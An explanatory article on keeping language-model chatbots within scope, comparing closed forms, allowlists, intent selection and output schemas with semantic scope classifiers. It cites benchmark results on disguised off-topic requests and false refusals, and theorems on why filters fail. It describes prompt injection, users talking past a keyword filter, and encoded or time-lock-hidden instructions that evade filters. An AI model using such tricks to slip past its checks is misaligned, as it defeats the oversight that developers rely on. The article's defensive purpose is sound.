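# Narrowing the interface instead of classifying meaning in language-model applications

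## What does it mean to narrow the interface?

Narrowing the interface of a language-model application means limiting in advance what users can submit and what the system can do and send back, through menus, forms, fixed lists of actions and fixed formats for answers. A large language model is a program that takes a text and continues it. The same model can continue a legal question, a recipe or half-written code, but companies build applications on it for much narrower purposes, such as answering one shop's customers, booking appointments or explaining a medicine leaflet. Developers can narrow the interface to keep an application within its domain, meaning the requests it ought to handle. Alternatively, they can accept any text and have a program judge from its meaning whether the request belongs.

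### The parts of an application

The developer's program sits between the user and the model. For each request, it assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt includes a developer message that states the application's purpose and rules, such as answering questions about the company's furniture, staying polite and promising no discounts. It also includes a user message that contains what the user typed. The program often adds documents, such as the current returns policy, to give the model facts that its training did not supply. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, compares the developer message to a function in a programming language and the user message to the function's arguments. OpenAI's models give the developer message priority over the user message.

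The comparison makes the arrangement look a little safer than it is. In ordinary code, an argument cannot rewrite the function it is passed to, but in a prompt the developer's instructions and the user's input are both text, so a user can type something that works as a new instruction. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend. The text may come from the user or from an email or web page that the program passes along. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, called the usual opening line about being a helpful customer service agent "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism" in CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026).

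A model outputs either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as an order lookup. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps. The program sends the model the prompt and a list of available tools; the model returns a call with its arguments filled in; the program's own code executes the call; the program sends back the result; and the model then gives a final answer or makes further calls. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* also notes that the model never runs the function itself. Ordinary code can therefore always check a request and reject it before the function runs.

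### Why keep it to one purpose?

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) worked through ten imagined applications, including a chatbot for a furniture retailer. The chatbot answers questions about opening hours, prices and assembly, and it can file returns, cancel orders and schedule an installation. Log-in checks can keep customers out of each other's orders, and the chatbot draws its answers from the company's own documents. So they considered the largest problem in the application to be getting the model to answer only requests about furniture. A customer could coax it into saying something off-topic or rude about the company, then embarrass the company with a screenshot.

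The Information's *Corporate chatbots gone wild* reports that the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing company Gap after a user got a chatbot running on Sierra's software to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The Conversation's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* reports that in January 2024 a customer of the parcel firm DPD, unable to find his parcel, got its chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then swear at him.

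Off-topic use can also raise the bill, because model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Kale estimated that a normal support exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a programming exercise more than 2,000. CIO reproduced the misuse of an Amazon chatbot from which users had extracted code for the Fibonacci sequence and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. How much such misuse costs is disputed. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told CIO that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models, and he doubted that the expense would be serious.

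Some of the stories are also doubtful. The events in a widely shared one about McDonald's probably never happened, according to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*. Chipotle said the viral post about its bot was photoshopped, but Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers got code out of the bot and connected it to a programming tool.

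A chatbot's answers can also make a company liable. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement refund afterwards, though the airline had no such policy. Moffatt sued and won, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Even a perfect filter for off-topic questions would have let his question through, because it was on topic and the harm came from the chatbot's answer. A developer may therefore need both to keep users on topic and to limit answers to what the company will stand behind.

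### Judging meaning, or limiting the options

Most chatbots accept free text, which users compose in their own words with no limit except length. To keep such a chatbot on topic, a developer can add a scope classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that judges from a request's meaning whether it is in the chatbot's domain. In the version documented in OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the developer describes the business in a sentence or two and sets a confidence threshold above which the check flags a message as off topic. The example uses a threshold of 0.7 and describes customer support for an online shop, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) frames the task more generally as judging whether the user's prompt is relevant to the developer's instructions. Such a check usually runs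 before the main model produces anything, and OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* pairs it with others that inspect the model's answer. A scope classifier can flag on-topic requests or miss off-topic ones, and people can try to fool it.

Limiting the options borrows from an older idea in computer security, the allowlist, which names what a system permits and refuses everything else. A blocklist lets in anything it doesn't forbid. CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting* (the title uses the older terms) bases the distinction on how each list treats inputs nobody thought to include. Whoever writes a blocklist has to foresee every bad input, and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for protection that fails because the list of forbidden inputs is incomplete. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus may be an example. By their own account, Reddit users worked out that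 a simple keyword filter stood between them and the underlying general-purpose model, and they talked their way past it.

An allowlist fails in the opposite way, by rejecting harmless input that its author forgot to include. Security guidance generally favors that kind of failure. UT Austin's *Perform whitelist validation wherever possible* tells programmers to accept only input that matches "a tightly defined specification", and to use a blocklist only where they cannot write one. The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input* sets a similar standard of accepting the input an application expects and rejecting the rest.

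The shop's scope description resembles an allowlist because it names permitted topics, but users submit sentences, so a person or program must still decide whether "my sister's sofa is nicer than mine, thoughts?" counts as a product question. A domain specification here means a written definition precise enough to decide whether any given input is in scope. A list of 400 product codes is precise enough for a product field, but two sentences about order status and shipping are too vague for a text box.

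### Four places to put a limit

The most direct limit is on **what users can submit**. A dropdown, a date or a number within a range is a closed field, meaning that the developer has listed or bounded its possible values in advance. An open field takes arbitrary text. A form collects several fields, and a template is a fixed sentence or record with marked places for values, such as "I want to return [product] because [reason]". If all the places take closed values, none of the user's own words reach the model. The program has to check each value as it arrives, because anyone with some technical skill can send a value that the on-screen menu never offered. UT Austin's sample code does this in a few lines. It compares the incoming value with a list of six *Star Trek* series and records an error for anything else. This is a membership check, which tests whether an input belongs to the specified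 domain without judging its meaning.

A developer can also keep the text box and limit **what the user's words are mapped onto**. The system has a fixed list of intents (things a user can ask it to do), and each intent may have slots (values it needs, such as an order number or a date). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call one version of this the action-selector pattern. In their customer-service example, the customer can write anything, and the model picks from three actions, which are fetching a link to the last order, pointing the customer to the password settings, and pointing them to the payment settings.

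A system with fixed intents still has to classify messages. "The legs on this thing are wonky, what now?" needs interpreting, and the model can interpret it wrongly, but the result has to come from a closed set. When a scope classifier accepts a message, the whole message goes to a model that can write anything in reply, whereas an intent classifier needs to pass on only the name of an intent and its slot values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add a condition: the system must remove the customer's prompt before the model composes a reply, or an injected instruction can still shape the answer. If the system does this and slot values also come from fixed lists, a hostile message can at worst select the wrong item. The list of intents also needs an entry for "none of these", or the request for a bolognese recipe will be matched to a service the customer did not want.

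Limits on **what the system can do** hold whatever anyone types. A chatbot with no refund tool cannot issue a refund, even if it promises one. The developer can also narrow the arguments each tool accepts. OpenAI advises developers to use enums, which are lists of permitted values, and to design functions so that invalid calls cannot be expressed. Its example of a design to avoid is a light switch with separate "on" and "off" settings, which allows a call that sets both. If a customer has already picked an order from a menu, OpenAI recommends that the developer's code pass on the order number and that the refund function have no field for it, so the model cannot get the number wrong. These limits do not restrict what the model writes to the user, so a bot whose only tool looks up orders can still print a Python program in the chat window.

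The remaining part of the interface is **what the system can return**. An output schema is a formal description of the fields and values that a model's answer may contain, such as one product code from the catalogue and one of three delivery statuses. Software can enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the schema. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends putting schemas between the steps of a larger system as well, because they remove the free-form channels through which an attacker could pass instructions from one step to the next. OpenAI adds that structure and isolation greatly reduce the risk without fully removing it. One reason is that a schema with an open text field, such as "explanation", still allows any text in that field.

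Pre-approved answers are stricter, since staff write them and the system only chooses which one to show, but someone has to maintain them. The Australian supermarket Woolworths found its assistant, Olive, chatting to shoppers about its "mother", probably because of an old script. Comments from the company suggested that staff had written the lines years earlier and that anything resembling a birth date triggered them.

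### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a general guide for developers who build on its models, endorses limits on both input and output. As of August 2026, the guide states that letting users choose from validated dropdown fields, such as a list of films on Wikipedia, "can be more secure than allowing open-ended text inputs". Returning material from a validated set, where possible, "can be safer than returning novel generated content". The guide also recommends capping the length of user input to help prevent prompt injection, and the length of model output to help prevent misuse.

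OpenAI words the claim cautiously and gives no measurements to support it. It is an engineering judgement, but a plausible one, because allowing fewer inputs leaves an attacker fewer to try. The guide's example of a validated output mixes the two strategies. A customer asks a question, and the system returns the best-matching support article instead of composing an answer. The customer still types free text, and a program still judges what it means. If the program judges badly, the customer gets the wrong article, but still one that the company wrote and approved.

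### A form for a furniture retailer

Suppose the furniture retailer replaces the text box with a form that has four closed fields, kept simple here so that the possible combinations can be counted. Request type has 5 values: return, exchange, repair, replacement part and cancellation. Product has 400 values, one for each item in the catalogue. Reason has 8 values: arrived damaged, part missing, wrong item, wrong colour, does not fit, faulty after use, late delivery and change of mind. Language has 3 values: English, French and Spanish.

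A customer whose table arrived with a cracked top chooses "exchange", the table, "arrived damaged" and "English". The program checks each value against its list of allowed values and refuses the submission if any value isn't listed. It then inserts the values into a template to produce text such as "The customer requests an exchange of this table because it arrived damaged; reply in English", and sends this to the model with the retailer's rules and the relevant page of its returns policy.

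The form blocks requests for a bolognese recipe without needing a classifier. But it limits only what customers submit. Unless the retailer also restricts the reply, the model writes it freely and can invent a refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Customers also can't ask whether the sofa will fit up a narrow staircase, a legitimate furniture question that the free-text chatbot would at least have tried to answer. Each such question lowers the form's coverage, which is the share of users' real requests that its fixed options can express.

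## Why is it hard to judge whether a free-text request is in scope?

If the furniture retailer keeps its text box, customers can ask about the narrow staircase, but a program has to decide whether each message is in scope. It can accept an off-topic request, or it can reject a legitimate question, which is called a false refusal. A developer can eliminate either error by refusing every request or none, so a useful test has to count both.

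### How well do models stay on topic?

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) counted both errors for chatbots with no separate scope classifier, where the model's only instructions on what to refuse are in the developer message. They wrote 21 such messages, for chatbots such as a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a human-resources assistant. Each message includes the chatbot's role, what it may and may not do, rules for resisting prompt injection, a stock reply to out-of-scope questions and worked examples. That is far more guidance than the two sentences in OpenAI's example of a scope description.

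For legitimate requests, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 questions per chatbot, and the researchers kept only those that all three annotators placed in the chatbot's domain. The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual exam questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. A Llama model then rewrote each exam question to look like something the chatbot handles while asking for the same answer. A second model judged that about 98.6% of the rewrites kept the original content. With Chinese and Hindi versions added, there were more than 220,000 test samples per model. Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones in English only.

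Their overall score, which they call operational safety, is the harmonic mean of two rates:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of legitimate requests the chatbot accepts. R is the share of off-topic requests it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. A chatbot that accepts everything has a perfect A but an R of zero, so its score is zero.

| Model (English, %) | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
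|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

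On average across two models from each of the six open-weight families, the chatbots accepted about 88% of legitimate requests and refused about 70% of plain off-topic questions, but they refused only 26% of disguised ones. Mistral (24B) was the best in this group at refusing disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did much better, so the weakness is not inherent to language models. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the low scores of small open models are a poor guide to how a strong current model would perform. But Lei and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove safety. With a further disguise, whose details they withheld, they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the chatbot's role.

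The test is also easier than real traffic in one respect, because exam questions have little to do with a bank helper's job and the unanimity rule removed legitimate questions that people might argue about. "My sister's sofa is nicer than mine, thoughts?" would probably have been removed.

Longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 (32B) refused 38% of plain off-topic questions in English, down from 97%. Lei and colleagues suspect that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting the question. But for Qwen-3 (30B), refusals of disguised questions rose from 24% to 93%.

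Accepting one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to accept the next. In a two-turn test of the human-resources assistant, the researchers first asked a disguised question that the model had already accepted, then asked another question. Llama-3.3 (70B) had refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions in that role, but it refused 53% after accepting the disguised one. Its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%.

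### What do the remedies cost?

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each a short instruction that the program adds after the user's message. One tells the model to go back to the developer's instructions before replying. It raised Llama-3.3 (70B)'s refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85% and lowered its acceptance of legitimate questions by only about one percentage point.

The same instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for disguised questions from 37% to 94%, but lowered its acceptance rate for legitimate ones from 97% to 57%. For Mistral (24B) in Hindi, the acceptance rate fell from 67% to 19%.

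The other instruction asks the model to reduce the user's question to its shortest form and then respond to that. With this addition, GPT-5 refused 75% of disguised questions, up from 63%, and its acceptance rate fell by less than a point. Gemma-3 (27B), however, refused fewer plain off-topic questions than before. Because an instruction that helps one model can make another worse, a developer who changes models has to measure both errors again.

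*SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar tension in the related task of refusing harmful requests. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked risky (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of the harmless prompts.

### Do separate classifiers do better?

A developer can also use a separate classifier to decide whether a request is in scope. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared two such classifiers on CLINC150, a public collection of short requests to a digital assistant. The CLINC150 test set has 4,500 requests that fit one of 150 intents and 1,000 that fit none. The first classifier was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Rodrigues and Vas trained on labelled examples. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the list of intents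 and no examples.

Haiku caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and RoBERTa caught 58.1%. RoBERTa did better on in-scope requests, picking the right intent 96.0% of the time against Haiku's 89.2%. The mistakes on in-scope requests included both wrong intents and false refusals. The published scores imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope requests, or 3.5%, while RoBERTa rejected only about a dozen. Haiku took about a second per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

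The difficulty depends heavily on how close the off-topic requests are to the domain. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a check that scores how foreign each request looks before the model writes any reply. It uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the request. The researchers set the cut-off using a sample of M legitimate requests, so that the chance of wrongly rejecting a new legitimate request is at most ε + 1/(M + 1), where ε is a share the developer chooses. With ε at 5% and a sample of 999, the limit is 5.1%.

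This guarantee covers only false refusals, and it holds only if future requests resemble the sample. Li and colleagues note that real traffic can change over time or adapt to the check.

In one paper's experiments, the check caught 94% of off-topic requests when travel requests were in scope and banking requests were out. It caught only 4% when one bank's customer requests were split into 38 intents in scope and 39 out. Another comparison in the same paper separated the banking intents much better, so the 4% may partly reflect the set-up. Still, a retailer's difficult cases are closer to this second test, because a question about repairing a rival's sofa is much nearer to the retailer's business than a request for a bolognese recipe.

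Rewording can cause false refusals too. Li and colleagues had a model paraphrase 500 legitimate banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. One variant of their check, which measures how far a request lies from familiar ones, rejected essentially all the paraphrases.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) had the same difficulty with nearby topics in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. Their method also used a model's internal activations, and its performance dropped sharply on CLINC150 with the smaller of the two models they tried. They attribute this to the features they extracted, which were coarser than the 150 intents and so made different intents look alike.

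Models can also fail to choose "none of these" when no category fits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a test in which four models sorted documents that belonged to none of sixteen categories. Depending on the model and the prompt, they rejected between 3% and 64% of the documents and assigned the rest to one of the categories. Sorting documents differs from judging chat requests, and the test did not measure false rejections, but a scope classifier with the same tendency would accept many out-of-scope requests.

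Every application also has its own rules. Guard models check a chatbot's messages, but companies train them mostly on general categories of harm, which don't include one business's ban on offering refunds. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced guard models that accept a developer's own rules, because existing models adapted to these poorly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well guardrails apply such rules, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 application-specific policies, and concluded that current ones still have clear limitations.

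A new chatbot also has no record of real off-topic messages to train a classifier on. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* used prompts generated by a language model both to train its classifiers and to benchmark them. Good results on those prompts don't show how the classifiers would handle real customers' messages.

### Filtering by meaning and filtering by form

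Better models and more data will probably improve all these figures. Whether any filter could be perfect is a question for computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot work out.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic rules from syntactic rules. A semantic rule concerns what a text means, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. A syntactic rule concerns its form, such as a ban on words from a given list. A program can check a syntactic rule by looking for a pattern, but "only furniture questions" is a semantic rule.

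The first argument applies to text that describes a program. It relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can always correctly answer a given question about what another program does by examining its code, unless the answer is the same for every program.

If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, it could also be used to tell whether any program P ever finishes. We could write a new program that simulates P and deletes a file only if the simulation finishes, then run the checker on the new program. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell whether P finishes for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

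A chatbot that accepts code or step-by-step instructions raises the same problem, since a filter may have to predict what the instructions would do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because computers have finite memory and chatbots accept messages of limited length. They point to malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is still hard. Most messages to a furniture retailer's chatbot aren't programs, so this argument matters mainly when someone deliberately sends one.

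The paper's second result does cover outputs of bounded length. It assumes that if a user describes a way of transforming text, such as a code, the model can apply it to its own answer. It also requires the filter to forbid any encoded version of a forbidden text that the user knows how to decode. Under these conditions, a filter that has no information about which codes the user knows must permit either every output or none.

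To prove this, suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. We can pair each text in a group of forbidden texts with a different permitted one. This pairing is a code, and a user who knows it could have asked the model to send the permitted partner of a forbidden text. A permitted text might therefore carry forbidden content, so under the requirement, the filter must forbid it. This contradicts the assumption that the filter permits the text, so no such filter can meet the requirement.

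Both conditions can be challenged. Language models make mistakes when they transform text, although Glukhov and colleagues argue that a model with a code interpreter could meet the assumption. Attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter permits, so they can't construct the exact pairing in the proof and must use a more general code.

The requirement is also stricter than a shop needs. If an answer reads like a sentence about delivery times and only a customer with the key can decode it into a recipe, the shop has lost a few tokens, but no one can embarrass it with a screenshot. The result matters more where the hidden content is itself dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues mention restricting inputs or outputs to a pre-approved set as a possible solution, though this would make the model less useful.

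### When can a filter be exact?

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a general condition for when an exact filter exists, meaning one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. The policy is decidable if some program, given any text, always finishes and correctly reports whether the text is in the set. Their Theorem 1 states that if a model can produce every possible text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

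A program that decides the policy can serve as an exact filter. Conversely, if an exact filter exists, a program can use it to decide whether any text w is forbidden. The filter judges an output together with the prompt that led to it, so the program first runs the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one at a time, until the model produces w. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. The program then gives the filter that prompt and w, and the verdict is correct because the filter is exact. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact filter.

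The second part of the theorem is that every filter for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and obtain a program that decides the policy. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many texts it should allow.

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, but a policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, as is one that forbids exactly the programs that would take some harmful action when run.

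The work is a technical report, marked as a first preprint version, and has not been peer reviewed. This matters less for Theorem 1, because its proof is short enough for readers to check. Amer and colleagues describe their results as consequences of well-known theorems, including Rice's. Their recommendations for policymakers depend more on judgement.

Theorem 1 concerns outputs, but the equivalent for requests is even simpler. Users can type any text, so a scope classifier that never made a mistake would be a program that decides the domain. Whether such a program could exist depends on the definition of the domain. The retailer's list of product codes is decidable, but "whatever a sensible member of staff would help with" doesn't specify a definite set of requests, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

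Amer and colleagues similarly argue that a policy becomes a well-defined set only when someone specifies it. For most customer-service chatbots, the lack of a precise definition of scope is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

Amer and colleagues themselves offer two qualifications about what Theorem 1 means in practice. Real chatbots stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a program could in principle check each output against a list of the forbidden ones. An exact filter therefore exists for any fixed length, but it may be impossible to build. A text of 500 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, can take about 10^715 forms, and for an undecidable policy no single method produces the right lookup table for every length.

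The other reply is that infinitely many mistakes can still be rare. Suppose a finite list covers more than 99% of what a chatbot writes in ordinary use. A filter that passed only the permitted texts on that list would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block an answer less than 1% of the time. Someone would still have to sort the list correctly, and no single algorithm can do that for every list if the policy is undecidable. But the theorem sets no minimum on the average error, so a filter can be accurate enough for ordinary use. A developer has to measure a filter's error to know whether it is.

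### Why doesn't a low average error stop an attacker?

An average error rate depends on who is sending the messages. In OffTopicEval, Qwen-3 (235B) missed about 0.7% of plain off-topic questions in English and about 71.3% of disguised ones. If people disguised 1% of their off-topic questions, the average miss rate would be about 1.4%. A developer might accept that rate, but someone who disguised every question would still get through about 71% of the time.

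Attackers can also try again, and they may need only one success, as with the rude poem that embarrassed DPD. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the wordings of some off-topic request, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 wordings then has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries 300 has a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from refusals and share what works, which generally helps the attacker.

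Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use. Let α be the chance that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The bound is α × σ × λ, regardless of the filter's average error.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, half of those succeed, and each success costs the retailer £500. The expected loss is then at least 25p per conversation, or £25,000 over 100,000 conversations. To lower that bound, the retailer has to make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging, for example by giving the chatbot no tool that issues refunds. Making the filter more accurate on ordinary customers' messages would not lower it. The bound also holds for decidable policies, so it doesn't depend on Theorem 1.

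### Can a cheap filter check an expensive model?

Even where an exact filter exists, it may take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that are faster than the model they protect. They consider this the realistic case because a developer could use an equally powerful filter in place of the model, and would then need a way to control the filter's own behavior. Speed also matters for scope classifiers, because running one on every message costs the developer money and makes customers wait.

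In their main theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no significantly faster filter can tell certain hostile prompts from innocent ones. A time-lock puzzle can be set quickly but cannot be solved without a long, predictable amount of computation. The hostile prompt hides its instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Cryptographers have proposed ways to build such puzzles, but the puzzles' security rests on unproven assumptions.

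They prove a similar result for filters on outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model. The result covers answers whose potential for harm is hard to judge, such as a long business plan with a discriminatory effect buried in it. It applies much less to answers that anyone can see are off topic, like a spaghetti recipe.

The theorem on prompts shows that such models can exist, but not that a retailer's chatbot is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but they say theoretical weaknesses have led to real attacks before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract flaw that had seemed artificial.

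Their proof also requires innocent prompts to vary widely, because the hostile ones have to blend in among them. Free text allows that variety, but a form with four dropdown lists leaves almost no room to hide a hostile prompt.

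## How do menus, forms and templates limit what users can submit?

When a form limits each field to a set of allowed values, the program doesn't have to interpret what the customer means. But the limit only holds if the server checks each submission, because a form can look restricted on screen while the server accepts any text.

### From the form to the prompt

The furniture retailer's developer starts by listing the permitted values for each of the form's four fields. Each value gets a short code, such as EXC for "exchange" and R1 for "arrived damaged". The web page shows customers the words and keeps the codes out of sight. When a customer presses the submit button, the browser sends the retailer's server a line of text like this:

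`type=EXC&product=T207&reason=R1&lang=en`

The server splits the line into names and values and checks them. It refuses the submission if a field is missing, repeated or not on the form, or if a value isn't on the list for its field. The developer can also restrict which values can appear together. For example, the server could refuse "repair" and "replacement part" when the reason is "change of mind", because someone who changed their mind doesn't need a repair.

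The program builds the prompt only after these checks. It uses each code to look up a phrase that the retailer's staff wrote, then puts the phrases into the template. EXC becomes "an exchange" and R1 becomes "because it arrived damaged". The program never copies the browser's text into the prompt. If a bug in the check let an unknown value through, the program would find no phrase for it and could stop there.

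Some lists depend on the customer. If the form has a menu of past orders, the server has to check the submitted order number against the logged-in customer's orders, because checking it against all orders would let customers submit each other's order numbers. If a model writes the form while the customer waits, the server has to save the options offered so that it can check the reply against them.

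### Why isn't a check in the browser enough?

The customer controls the browser, which runs on their own machine. Its developer tools let them edit the page and replace R1 with any sentence. A short script can also send the same line of text to the server without opening the page. The line itself doesn't show whether it came from a menu.

A dropdown with eight options limits what most customers can submit. But if the server puts the submitted reason into the prompt without checking it against those options, anyone who can edit a web page can submit any text. A length limit that only the browser enforces can be bypassed in the same way.

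OpenAI recommends "validated" dropdown fields, but validation protects the model only if it runs on a machine that the developer controls, not in the user's browser. Browser checks are still convenient for honest customers, who find out at once if they forgot to choose a product.

### Treating valid input as a language

Checking a whole submission before acting on any of it is a central rule of language-theoretic security, or LangSec, an approach to writing software that takes input from strangers. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) presents the approach with examples of real security flaws in common network protocols. A formal language is a set of strings, such as the lines of text that the retailer's server accepts. A recogniser is a program that reports whether a given string belongs to the language.

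According to LangSec's *The Tower of Babel*, software that takes untrusted input can be trustworthy only if it treats all valid input as a formal language and the input-handling code as a recogniser for that language. "Only" seems too strong, but the practical rules that follow from the idea are sensible. LangSec warns against the "shotgun parser", where programmers scatter input checks through the code that acts on the input. With checks scattered this way, the retailer's program could book a courier before checking whether the reason code is valid.

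Input can also get past a check when two parts of a system read it differently. Sassaman and colleagues formalised this kind of exploit as a parse tree differential attack. Suppose a customer sends a line with two reasons, R1 and a sentence of their own. If the checking code reads the first and the prompt-building code reads the second, the submission passes the check and the sentence reaches the model. The retailer's server avoids this by refusing repeated fields and giving the prompt-building code the checked values instead of the original line.

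According to LangSec, a recogniser should also be only as powerful as the format requires, because simpler machines are easier to reason about. But a recogniser that is too weak for its format causes problems too. HTML, the language of web pages, lets elements nest to any depth, which a basic pattern matcher with a fixed amount of memory can't track. LangSec work attributes much cross-site scripting to programmers who checked HTML with such matchers. In these attacks, an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers.

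For some complex formats, no recogniser can work. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* links such formats to the undecidable problem behind Rice's theorem. It also describes an exploit as an unexpected computation that someone's input sets off, and prompt injection fits that description well. A recogniser can confirm that a message has at most 500 characters, but no known grammar separates the sentences a model will follow as instructions from those it will treat as information.

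### Why is the check fast?

Closed fields avoid this difficulty. LangSec recommends starting with a description of valid input, such as a grammar or a deterministic finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one character at a time.

Suppose the retailer's order numbers consist of two capital letters followed by six digits. The automaton starts in state 0. Two capital letters move it to state 1 and then state 2, and six digits move it one state at a time to state 8. Any other character, including a ninth, sends it to a reject state that it never leaves. The automaton accepts the string if it is in state 8 when the string ends.

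In general, the developer stores the permitted moves in a table δ. For a string of characters x₁ to xₙ, the program starts in state q₀ and computes

qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

for each i from 1 to n. It accepts the string if qₙ is one of the accepting states. Each character takes one table lookup, so the time is proportional to the length of the string. A set is regular if some finite automaton can recognise it this way.

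Every finite set of strings is regular, because an automaton can recognize it with one state for each possible beginning of a permitted string, plus one reject state. For the language codes en, es and fr, the beginnings are the empty string, e, f, en, es and fr. Reading an e moves the automaton from the empty string to e, and then reading an s moves it to es, an accepting state. The same construction works for 400 product codes.

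A correct program of this kind accepts every value on the list and refuses all others. A scope classifier can't guarantee that, however well it scores on a benchmark. But the guarantee depends on what the developer put on the list. If they forgot the reason "too heavy to carry upstairs", the server will refuse it every time.

### Templates with fixed and variable parts

Developers often want more variety than a few menus allow. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates for this purpose, and they formally define a prompt template as a sequence

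T = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), with each tᵢ in Σ ∪ V.

Σ is the vocabulary of ordinary tokens, and V is a separate vocabulary of variable tokens. Each variable token points to content that the program keeps in memory outside the model.

Their example is an assistant that can read and send email. One of its templates is "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]." If we count each word and the full stop as one token, this template has eight fixed tokens and three variable ones. Another template is "Provide a summary of the email from [Sender] with the subject [Subject]."

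Glukhov and colleagues prefer templates to lists of banned words because people can misspell a banned word and still be understood. A template restricts what the whole string can be, so misspelling doesn't help an attacker. They suggest that a model could choose the template that best fits a user's free text, though a menu lets the user choose it directly.

The protection depends on how the application handles the variables, which the definition leaves open. In the strictest arrangement, the model receives the scheduling template with [Attendees], [Date] and [Time] unfilled. It determines that the request needs a calendar entry, and ordinary code fills in the real names and times when it creates the entry. The model never receives the values, so a developer can review how it handles the template without knowing what users will enter.

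When the model needs the values, for example to warn that the date is a public holiday, the program can insert a date from a date picker, and the model still sees only values that the developer allowed. Attendees are harder to restrict, because someone, perhaps the contacts themselves, typed the names that the program inserts from the user's address book.

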